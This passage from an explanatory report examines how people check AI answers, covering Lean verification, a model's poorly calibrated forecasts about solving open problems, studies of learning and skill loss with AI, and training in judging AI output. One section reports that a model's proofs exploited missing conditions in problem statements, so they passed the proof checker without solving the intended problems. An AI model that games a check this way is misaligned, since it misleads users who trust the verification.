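Kontorovich quotes an imaginary dialogue from 2000 by the mathematician Tim Gowers that shows the difference. A mathematician asks a computer whether certain large sets of numbers must contain three evenly spaced numbers, a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer says yes and sets d to zero. This answer is correct but useless, because it amounts to picking the same number three times.

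Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to solve open problems in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. Two of its answers took advantage of conditions missing from the written questions. In one case, the wording allowed a quantity to be zero, so an equation meant to restrict the solution placed no restriction on it. The proof checker Lean accepted both proofs, although neither solved the intended problem.

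A certificate from Lean can also depend on assumptions. Its main mathematics library lacks some concepts these problems need, so for several of the harder proofs the researchers entered certain geometric facts as assumptions, and Lean checked the rest. They also had one AI model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original. This exposed mistakes in two earlier drafts, including a missing condition, and the researchers corrected them.

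Formal checking still saves a lot of work. Khaitan and colleagues' 13 files contain about 13,000 lines, but a mathematician who trusts Lean can concentrate on the statements, definitions and assumptions. Kontorovich, who sits on an advisory board for Lean, would gladly use an AI that produced only ten papers a year if each came with a formally verified proof and he had learned to read formal statements well. Most people haven't learned to read them, and many of their questions can't be fully stated in formal terms. Lean could check the mathematics behind a paired t-test, but not whether the exercises helped the patients' knees.

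### How far a model's own confidence helps

A model's confidence could help users decide where to direct their effort. Khaitan and colleagues tested this by having the model choose 100 conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On 12 August 2026 it gave a probability for each, then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers later excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or were flawed.

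The model settled nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, although its average stated probability was 61.7%:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open research problems in three weeks, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. By the Brier score, those forecasts were less accurate than guessing 50% every time. The model often mistook a promising first step for a nearly complete proof. Solving the problem it rated at 90% depended on proving a set of inequalities, which it couldn't do.

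The model's ranking of the problems was more useful. The AUC was 0.71, so a problem it went on to solve usually had a higher rating than one it didn't. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with the highest-rated ones. The AUC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of them closely related. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

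These were also forecasts about whether the model would find a solution, not ratings of finished answers. They could help a user decide which problems to give to an AI, but a high forecast is not a reason to accept the AI's proof.

### When errors are rare

Kontorovich imagines an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and might miss it even then. He wants certainty in mathematics, since later results build on earlier ones, and says even 99.999% accuracy would not be enough. Most users can tolerate some errors, but they have the same difficulty finding them.

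Dev, the imaginary user who catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones, did reasonably well with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the answers he rejected were wrong. Suppose he switches to an AI that is right 95% of the time, and he judges its answers just as well as before. Out of 100 answers, five are wrong, and he rejects three of them. He also rejects 15% of the 95 right answers, which is about 14. Only three of the roughly 17 answers he rejects are wrong.

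In the notation of the value-of-checking formula, the share of flagged answers that are wrong is:

(1 − p)h / [(1 − p)h + pf]

As p rises, the share falls, even if h and f stay the same. For 1,000 answers, Dev's results would be:

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers | Answers flagged | Flagged and wrong | Share of flags that are wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 240 | 120 | 50% | 80 |
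| 95% | 50 | about 173 | 30 | 17% | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | about 155 | 6 | 4% | 4 |

Dev's checking is still useful when 95% of the AI's answers are right. Of every 100 answers, he accepts about 83, and about 98% of those are right. But if he throws away the 17 he flags, he loses 14 right answers to avoid three wrong ones. He would do better to treat the flagged answers as a shortlist for a statistician, who would find three of the five errors by reading 17 answers instead of 100.

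People may also be worse at catching errors when errors are rare. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, partly because they become more willing to decide that nothing is there. Reading an argument is different from scanning an image, so the effect may differ in size for AI answers or not occur at all.

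If Dev did react this way, his threshold could rise while his d′ stayed at 1.29. If he then caught 40% of errors, he would wrongly reject about 6% of correct answers. In 100 answers, he would flag about eight, two of which would be wrong, and miss three errors instead of two. The change might feel like an improvement because he would have fewer false alarms.

What he learns afterwards could push him in that direction. If he investigates all 17 answers he flagged, he will find that about 14 were right, but nothing prompts him to recheck the two wrong answers he accepted.

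## Whether people learn to check by using AI

Dev could judge thousands of AI answers without getting better at it, because he rarely hears about the errors he missed. Practice improves judgement only when people commit to a verdict, find out whether it was right, and face problems similar enough that a lesson from one applies to the next.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when they give plentiful, accurate feedback and "wicked" when feedback is missing or misleading. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Klein had studied firefighters whose quick judgements were often good and Kahneman had studied experts whose confident forecasts were often bad. They agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only when a situation offers valid cues and they have had enough practice, with quick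 and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that people can feel confident even when neither condition is met.

### What is missing when a user accepts a hard answer

A physiotherapist has good conditions for learning when she treats knees. She predicts how far a patient will be able to bend the joint after six weeks, then measures it, and she has seen enough similar injuries to learn from a wrong prediction.

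When she accepts the chatbot's p-value, she may never judge for herself whether it is right. If she had written down "probably right, 80% sure", she would have something to compare with the outcome, but she will never see the outcome if the clinic drops the programme. The rule for choosing between the two t-tests stays the same, so she could learn it once and keep using it. The chatbot is less predictable, since it may choose the right test tomorrow if she words the question differently, and its next version may make other mistakes.

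Programmers often get better feedback, since they can run AI-written code and see within seconds whether it works. But running the code doesn't reveal every fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

When errors are rare, users learn slowly even from accurate feedback. Suppose a user gets ten answers a day from an AI that is right 95% of the time, and later finds out whether a random tenth of them were right. On average, she will learn of one wrong answer every 20 days. To estimate her error-catching rate to within about 20 percentage points, she would need roughly 23 wrong answers, which would take 460 days, and by then she would probably be using a different model.

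Using AI could also teach people the subject, how to check answers, and where AI tends to go wrong. The physiotherapist might learn what a paired test is, get into the habit of asking what a method assumes, or discover that chatbots sometimes pick the wrong test. She could learn any one of these without the others, so a test of her knowledge of statistics would not show whether she had become better at catching errors.

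### Six months of growing ChatGPT use

The survey by Hümmer and colleagues comes closest to following people as they gain experience with AI. The researchers questioned students and staff in three rounds over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first round to 95.7% in the last. In each round, participants also attempted the same four maths problems, with or without ChatGPT, and the researchers marked their answers.

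The paper's abstract reports a "systematic accuracy decline" from 95.2% to 47.8%, which a reader could easily take for a decline over the six months. In fact, both figures come from the last round, and they compare the easiest problem with the hardest. The full results show little change over time:

| Problem | Round 1 correct | Round 2 correct | Round 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 150 | 20 of 20 | 28 of 31 | 20 of 21 |
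| Identifying a right-angled triangle | 17 of 20 | 21 of 22 | 17 of 21 |
| Probability with two draws | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Maximising profit within constraints | 10 of 20 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 23 |
| All four | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

Accuracy fell just as steeply from the easiest problem to the hardest in the first round, when only about half of the participants used AI every day. The pattern mainly shows that some problems were harder than others. Each level of difficulty also had only one question. With so few answers, true accuracy on the profit problem could have risen or fallen by well over 20 percentage points between the first and last rounds.

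Participants do seem to have been overconfident about the profit problem. In the last round, 93.8% of those who answered a question about whether the solution was correct thought it was, but only 48% of submitted answers were correct. The first figure appears to be 15 of 16 people, while the second is 11 of all 23 participants. If both questions concerned the same solution, between four and twelve of those 15 people were wrong. The published scores also combine people who asked ChatGPT with people who did not, so it is not possible to tell from them how many wrong answers came from the AI.

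Participants said whether they could check an answer, but nobody tested how well they could do it. The share who thought they could check complex problems in general fell from 65.0% to 59.1%, while the share who said they could prove the solution to the profit problem rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. For problems they called difficult, the general figure fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. Hümmer and colleagues treat this as a sign of eroding skill. It could also reflect better monitoring, if people had overrated themselves at the start, or it could mean nothing, since a few people's answers account for the whole difference.

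The paper also has some inconsistencies. One table gives the final accuracy on the profit problem as 13.0% and another gives it as 47.8%, and the text sometimes gives daily use in the first round as 76.2%.

People joined and left between rounds, and the researchers compared group totals instead of following individuals. They had no comparison group without AI, and they say the study cannot establish causes. A small volunteer sample like this can show that a group's AI use grew a great deal without any visible improvement in its answers, but not whether AI use made anyone better or worse at checking.

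### Skill in the subject

The evidence is much better on whether people learn a subject while using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. The tasks were doable without AI, since 22 of the 26 people in that group finished both within the 35-minute limit.

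Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without using AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Much seems to have depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

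| What people did | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
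| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took only slightly longer than those who had the AI write everything. The groups are tiny, though. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with. If so, telling others to copy them would help less than the table suggests.

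The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to work fast, so they had little reason to learn the library well. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for similar effects over a much longer period, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and manipulate a graph on the screen.

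Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a separate placement test, students also got faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised, so it is unlikely that they had simply become quicker at mathematics.

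In 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. At that rate, someone who would previously have got 60% right would get about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were copying mostly correct answers from AI.

The estimated fall is 25%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and the study times and test results came from different sets of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. But their results fit an experiment they cite, in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice than those without GPT-4, but 17% worse on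 a later exam taken without AI.

Without AI, people often would not have done the work at all, but these comparisons all assume that they would have done it themselves. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI had newly enabled them to do. About 37% described work they could not do before, and some said they had learned new skills. They may have overestimated how much they learned, but someone who would never have opened a statistics textbook still gains by learning a little from a chatbot. That person will also be taking on problems whose answers they are poorly equipped to check.

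### Skill at checking

The most direct way to see whether people's checking improves would be to test them on AI answers with known errors before and after a period of AI use, but none of these studies did this. The closest evidence is from Shen and Tamkin's quiz, where the groups differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code.

Participants had very different amounts of practice at this. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to correct that misunderstanding before the program would run. The programmers without AI were committing to a solution, finding out that it was wrong and trying again. Most of the AI group ran code that worked the first time, which gave them little to learn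 from.

The analysis by question type was not planned in advance, and the quiz did not ask people to judge AI answers. Still, someone who understands a library less well will probably miss more errors in AI-written code that uses it, at least when the tests don't reveal them.

The four people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or verify their code had the lowest scores. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but relying on AI to check is common. In the last round of the survey by Hümmer and colleagues, 70% of participants said they used AI to check correctness, up from 52% in the first. A second opinion from a chatbot can catch errors, but it gives users weaker feedback on their own judgement than running a program or asking an expert, because the chatbot may repeat the mistake.

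AI may also replace some of the people who used to give feedback. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, reports that they now ask AI many of the questions they used to ask senior colleagues. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, but still asked about the project and its design. Most of the developers thought learning through AI was shallower. A senior colleague who answers a question may also notice that it rests on a misunderstanding, and may still be there when the resulting code fails.

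Experienced programmers have similar worries. In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. The company described a "paradox of supervision" in which using its Claude models well requires supervising them, which takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude too much. Some engineers occasionally worked without Claude to maintain their skills. Others were less concerned, and engineers generally preferred to delegate work they could easily check. The company did not test whether anyone's skills had declined, so this is evidence only of a plausible concern among people who use AI heavily.

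Some evidence suggests that people do learn to check by using AI. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a year of ChatGPT conversations from 36 American undergraduates, 10,536 messages in all. The researchers coded 1,882 messages by hand and used GPT-4o to label the whole set, then checked samples of its labels. Some students explained their own reasoning to ChatGPT to test their understanding, instead of just asking for the answer. Others challenged its replies, supplied missing context or started again when it failed. Ammari and colleagues call the ability to diagnose AI failures and recover from them "repair literacy", and argue that students develop it through everyday use.

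These logs are better evidence of what students do than a questionnaire would be. They show that at least some students monitor their own understanding and respond to errors without being taught to. But students can correct only the errors they notice, so a log with 50 successful corrections could also contain 50 or 500 errors that nobody spotted. To show that students were learning to check, the researchers would need to know which replies were wrong and whether students caught a larger share of them as the year went on.

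A student who explains her reasoning to a chatbot commits to a view before she sees the reply, unlike a student who just pastes in the question. But if the reply contradicts her reasoning, she still needs a reliable way to find out which is right.

### Knowledge of where AI goes wrong

People could learn where AI fails without learning anything about the subject. A physiotherapist who has seen three chatbots choose the wrong statistical test might start sending all questions about which test to use to a statistician.

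Some users have a rough idea of when to be careful. In every round of the survey by Hümmer and colleagues, participants expected more AI errors on complex problems than on simple ones. In the last round, 48% thought all of the AI's results were correct for simple problems, compared with 5% for complex ones. Expecting more errors on complex problems is a sensible starting point, although the problems people find hard are not always the ones AI gets wrong. Participants already expected this in the first round, so they may not have learned it from six months of use.

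Experience does not even reliably teach people how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants, using GPT-4o and tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or thanking a party guest. These tasks were easy for both people and AI, so the studies don't directly test how people check hard answers. But they are a good test of whether people learn from using the tool, because the time a task takes is much easier to observe than a hidden error.

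In the second study, people expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. They predicted their time without AI fairly well (they expected 99 seconds and took 94), but they expected to take 43 seconds with AI and took 86. Writing the prompt alone took longer than they had expected the whole task to take with AI. On the easier tasks, people were about ten seconds slower with AI.

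The third study tested whether experience would correct these beliefs. Some of the 592 participants had to do two tasks with AI, and others did two without it. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster alone, although AI once again saved them no time on average.

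This result arose partly because participants never found out how long the alternative would have taken, since they could not see the timer and nobody did the same task both ways. Yu and colleagues suggest that participants may also have repeated what they had just done out of inertia. The researchers measured choices immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade within a day or grow into a habit.

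The evidence on longer-term learning is only correlational. Among the new students who took the generative AI literacy test, scores were almost unrelated to AI use. In the LSAT experiments, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. None of these studies followed the same people over time or measured whether they could predict which answers would be wrong.

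### Measurements still missing

A study that could settle the question would follow the same people for a year or more, starting before they used AI much in the subject. Every few months, they would judge a new set of saved AI answers with known errors and predict which kinds of question a current model would get wrong. They would also solve similar problems without AI, so that researchers could measure their skill in the subject.

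The saved answers would need to be equally difficult each time, or people could seem to improve just because a set was easier. One set should come from the same old model throughout, to show whether people's checking had changed. Another should come from whichever model they were using at the time, because people who have learned to spot an old model's mistakes may still miss those of the current one.

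The study should also record how often people learn whether an answer they accepted was right. If programmers improved and physiotherapists did not, the difference might come from the feedback they got rather than their talent or effort.

A comparison group without AI would be hard to maintain. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Few people would give up AI for a year. Researchers could instead let everyone use AI and randomly choose who receives feedback. Each week, half of the participants would learn which answers were right in a random sample of those they had accepted, while the other half would carry on as usual. If only the first group got better at catching errors, the lack of feedback would be a large part of the problem, and designed exercises could supply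 it.

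## Training people to judge AI answers

People rarely learn from everyday use which AI answers they were wrong to accept, but a course can show them. A teacher can collect answers with known errors, ask learners to judge them, and then reveal the errors they missed. This training should leave people with a skill, unlike prompts and displays that help only while they are on the screen. The test of this is how well people judge AI answers to new problems some time after the course ends.

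### Calibration training without AI

Psychologists were training people to judge their own answers long before chatbots existed. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave small groups of volunteers two-choice general knowledge questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, the volunteers completed 11 sessions of 200 questions and received detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

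The researchers tested the volunteers on other tasks that involved stating probabilities. The improvement carried over modestly to several of these tasks and not at all to two others. Since people improved so quickly, they may have learned something simple, such as to lower their confidence in every answer. Doing so is useful, but it doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong.

Suppose Eva judges 100 AI answers and makes 30 mistakes. She is 95% sure of half of her verdicts and 85% sure of the rest. Training could make her less confident in everything, or it could make her confidence a better guide to her mistakes:

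| | Before training | Lower confidence only | Better sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 50 surer verdicts | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Confidence in the other 50 | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| Mistakes among the 50 surer verdicts | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| Mistakes among the other 50 | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Mistakes found by rechecking 30 of the less sure verdicts | about 10 | about 10 | 15 |

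Lowering every rating by 20 points improves Eva's Brier score but not her AUC, because her ratings stay in the same order. If she had time to recheck 30 verdicts, she would find about ten mistakes, barely more than the nine she would expect from picking at random. With better sensitivity, she would find 15.

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) tested whether feedback improves metacognitive sensitivity. In two experiments, 518 participants made simple visual judgements. About half got feedback after each judgement on whether they were right, and the others got none. Feedback improved calibration but had no effect on metacognitive sensitivity, even after seven days of training.

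Carpenter and colleagues (2019) reported a more hopeful result in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. Over eight sessions of a visual task, 29 people received feedback on their confidence ratings, while a comparison group of 32 received feedback only on their decisions. Brier scores improved more in the group that received feedback on confidence, including on new images and on a memory task they had not practised. Brier scores can improve without any gain in sensitivity, as Eva's example shows, but the researchers attributed the improvement partly to higher metacognitive efficiency and partly to a shift in confidence.

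In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat the finding and failed. They pointed out that the original experiment had not rewarded participants in the first session, and that its instructions about the confidence scale did not match its payment rule. When they ran similar training without these problems, they found moderate evidence that it did not improve metacognition.

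Feedback may help more when people have a new cue to learn. In an experiment in which an AI predicted which colour of dot was most common and gave a confidence score, participants became steadily better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. They learned even when higher scores meant lower accuracy. But a single number is an easy cue. The physiotherapist has to judge a page of statistics, and nothing on it clearly shows that the chatbot chose the wrong test.

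### Learning where a model fails

A course can also supply cues by describing the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures of whether such a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

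Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 statistics questions and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the questions involve repeated measurements of the same patients, and it gets 20 of those wrong. This pattern has a coverage of 20% (20 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong answers to 40 right ones). A physiotherapist who takes all 60 questions to a statistician will avoid a fifth of the chatbot's errors, but 40 of the consultations will be unnecessary.

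As models improve, they may have fewer predictable weaknesses that users can be taught to watch for. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills where the model got at least one answer in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

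The researchers then tested the teaching on 20 people, all doctoral students in language processing or their friends. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail.

The study had no comparison group, and people may do better on familiar questions for other reasons. The results also varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants apparently applied some descriptions to questions that did not fit them. Learners therefore need practice in recognising a pattern, in addition to a description of it.

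Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the same questions and descriptions and found that the teaching did not improve the answers people gave with GPT-3.5's help. The two results are compatible because someone may correctly predict that the model will fail and still be unable to solve the problem herself, as is usual in a difficult domain. Her prediction helps her only if she can suspend judgement or find help.

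### AI literacy lessons

Schools tend to teach about AI more broadly. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then they practised judging answers and improving prompts on topics unrelated to the later test.

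Two days later, 76 of these pupils each worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. So did 40 pupils who had not attended the workshop. The problems were hard for both groups, even with AI. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts each pupil saw left out information that the chatbot needed:

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
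| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers also differed more between good and poor prompts, which suggests that these pupils were better at noticing inadequate answers. However, the analysis covered only prompts that pupils had accepted, and poor prompts were likely to produce vague or incomplete answers, which are easier to notice than confident errors. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources.

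The workshop most clearly changed what pupils did. They were only slightly better at telling good prompts from poor ones after it (a d′ of 0.53, compared with 0.28 without the workshop), and that difference could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on their doubts. If so, it improved their control more than their monitoring.

Doubt alone could lower pupils' scores. Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored about four points lower, out of 20, when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils' scores did not drop when they replaced a good prompt, perhaps because they had practised rewriting prompts.

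The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less motivated than those who took it. Two days is also a short time, but the test used new problems, which makes it better evidence of a transferable skill than a test on the workshop's own exercises.

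Puppart and Aru (2025) measured over-reliance directly in *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations*, with less encouraging results. They randomly assigned high-school students either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students followed the wrong recommendations about half of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. It did make them ignore more of the correct ones, so if anything they became worse at telling the two apart. Practice at finding AI's mistakes may be much more useful than reading about them.

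### Feedback on how people use AI

Some training concerns how much work people hand over to AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes an August 2026 experiment in which 704 adults in the UK practised arithmetic with fractions. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with an AI assistant alone, or with the assistant and one or both of two additions: feedback and a points system that rewarded asking for less help. The assistant used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. Everyone saw the correct solution after each of ten practice problems, then took a six-question test without AI that required the same operations on new fractions.

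After each practice problem, a language model wrote the person a short feedback note. The note described what they had asked the assistant to do and what this meant for their practice. For example, someone who had asked for the full solution might read that they had practised following the working rather than producing it. The note ended with something to consider about their own understanding.

| | People | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Test score without AI | Mean AUC |
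|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% | 0.75 |
| AI alone | 137 | 18% | 62% | 0.70 |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% | 0.75 |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% | 0.76 |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% | 0.72 |

Among people who had AI, feedback reduced requests for full answers by about five percentage points and raised test scores by about the same amount. The researchers had predicted both effects. But the true gain in scores could plausibly be from about zero to 11 points, and those who received feedback scored about as well as people who had practised without AI. The points system did not clearly change either outcome.

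Feedback mainly seemed to make people less likely to ask for full answers on problem after problem. About 38% of people who received only feedback asked for at least one full answer, almost the same share as those with AI alone. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

This change in behaviour did not come with better self-assessment. All five groups underestimated their test scores, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The differences in AUC, which the researchers could calculate for only 401 people, could also be due to chance.

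The AUC measures how well people judged their own unaided answers, not how well they could judge AI answers. The researchers had designed the assistant to be correct, so participants had no planted errors to catch. The notes also didn't say whether an answer was right, which is the information calibration training depends on. The experiment is evidence that feedback can protect practice in a subject. This may help people recognise errors later, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

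### Marking AI solutions as homework

If learners need subject knowledge to recognise errors, it matters whether they gain it by evaluating AI solutions as well as by solving problems. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) compared the two in an algorithms course at Purdue University. The 220 students were randomly assigned, in their usual working groups, to two versions of the homework. On the hardest exercise in each of the first three assignments, some students solved the problem, while the others asked GPT-4o for a solution and then had to find any errors in it and explain how serious they were. The students swapped tasks for the last three assignments.

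In one exercise, students had to devise a way to build the longest possible roller coaster from spare parts, each with its own climbs and drops. The ride had to start and end on the ground and never go below it. The solution was to sort the parts by their lowest point before choosing which ones to use. GPT-4o didn't sort them, so its method failed. A later exam question about stock trading required much the same reasoning, so the researchers could see whether students had learned the idea or only the example.

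Neither kind of homework led to clearly better exam results:

| | Evaluated AI solutions | Solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm exam, out of 101 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Final exam, out of 113 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Related midterm question, out of 15 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Related final question, out of 15 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The related midterm question was too hard to show much, because at least half of the students in each group scored zero. The homework also differed only slightly between the groups, since the modified exercise was worth 10 of the 100 points in each assignment. A course with much more evaluation could have different effects. Still, evaluating some solutions instead of writing their own did not seem to set students back much.

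The exams tested problem-solving, and Dickey and colleagues acknowledge that the exams may have missed skills such as recognising subtle flaws in plausible solutions. In homework from the second half of the course, students averaged 6.7 out of 10 for evaluating solutions and 4.2 for solving the same problems, but graders used different criteria for the two tasks, so these marks do not make up for what the exams may have missed.

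The researchers also chose problems that GPT-4o consistently got wrong. A student who assumed every solution was flawed would have been right, although she would still have had to explain the flaw to earn full marks. Training needs to include correct solutions too, or learners could succeed by rejecting everything.

### Trained physicians and flawed advice

Physicians have the subject knowledge that most chatbot users lack, so a course on AI might be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some received suggestions without errors,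 while others received suggestions in which the researchers had deliberately inserted clinically significant errors.

About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, and those in the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse. Their training should have been relevant. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), describes a programme that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

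The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead these physicians despite their medical expertise and 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had received it. To find out, researchers would also need to give flawed and error-free advice to untrained physicians. For example, if flawed advice lowered scores by 20 points among untrained physicians and by 12 among trained ones, the training would have prevented eight points of the loss.

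The comparison also can't separate two effects. Error-free suggestions may have raised physicians' scores above what they could have achieved alone, and flawed suggestions may have lowered them. A group working without AI would show how much each effect contributed to the gap. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians, which is closer to a checking tool than to further training.

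### A worked training session

These experiments suggest how to design a session for physiotherapists who want to judge AI advice about statistical tests. Few of them could reliably choose the right test on their own, but a statistician can say which answers are right.

The statistician prepares 60 short problems about patient data, each with one correct and one flawed AI answer. Learners judge 20 answers during the session, 20 at the end and 20 three months later. Each set contains ten correct and ten flawed answers in random order, and a learner never sees both answers to the same problem. The statistician makes the three sets as equal in difficulty as possible.

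The session begins with a short lesson on the subject. Learners practise asking who supplied each measurement, what kind of variable it is and what the study compares. These questions give them specific things to check, so they can rely on more than a general feeling that the answer is suspicious.

For each practice answer, the physiotherapist accepts it, rejects it or says that she cannot tell, in which case she still makes a best guess. She writes down her confidence and a reason before she learns whether the AI was right, so she can't later persuade herself that she knew all along. She then reads the statistician's explanation, even when her verdict was correct, because she may have rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason.

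She could also ask the chatbot how confident it is and record its reply beside her own rating. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that language models' high ratings usually go with correct answers, but that the models tend to be overconfident. After 20 answers, she will have some idea of whether this chatbot's ratings are useful on problems like hers.

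Next, she sorts the wrong answers by type. Her results might look like this:

| Error in the AI answer | Wrong answers | Caught | Average confidence when she missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
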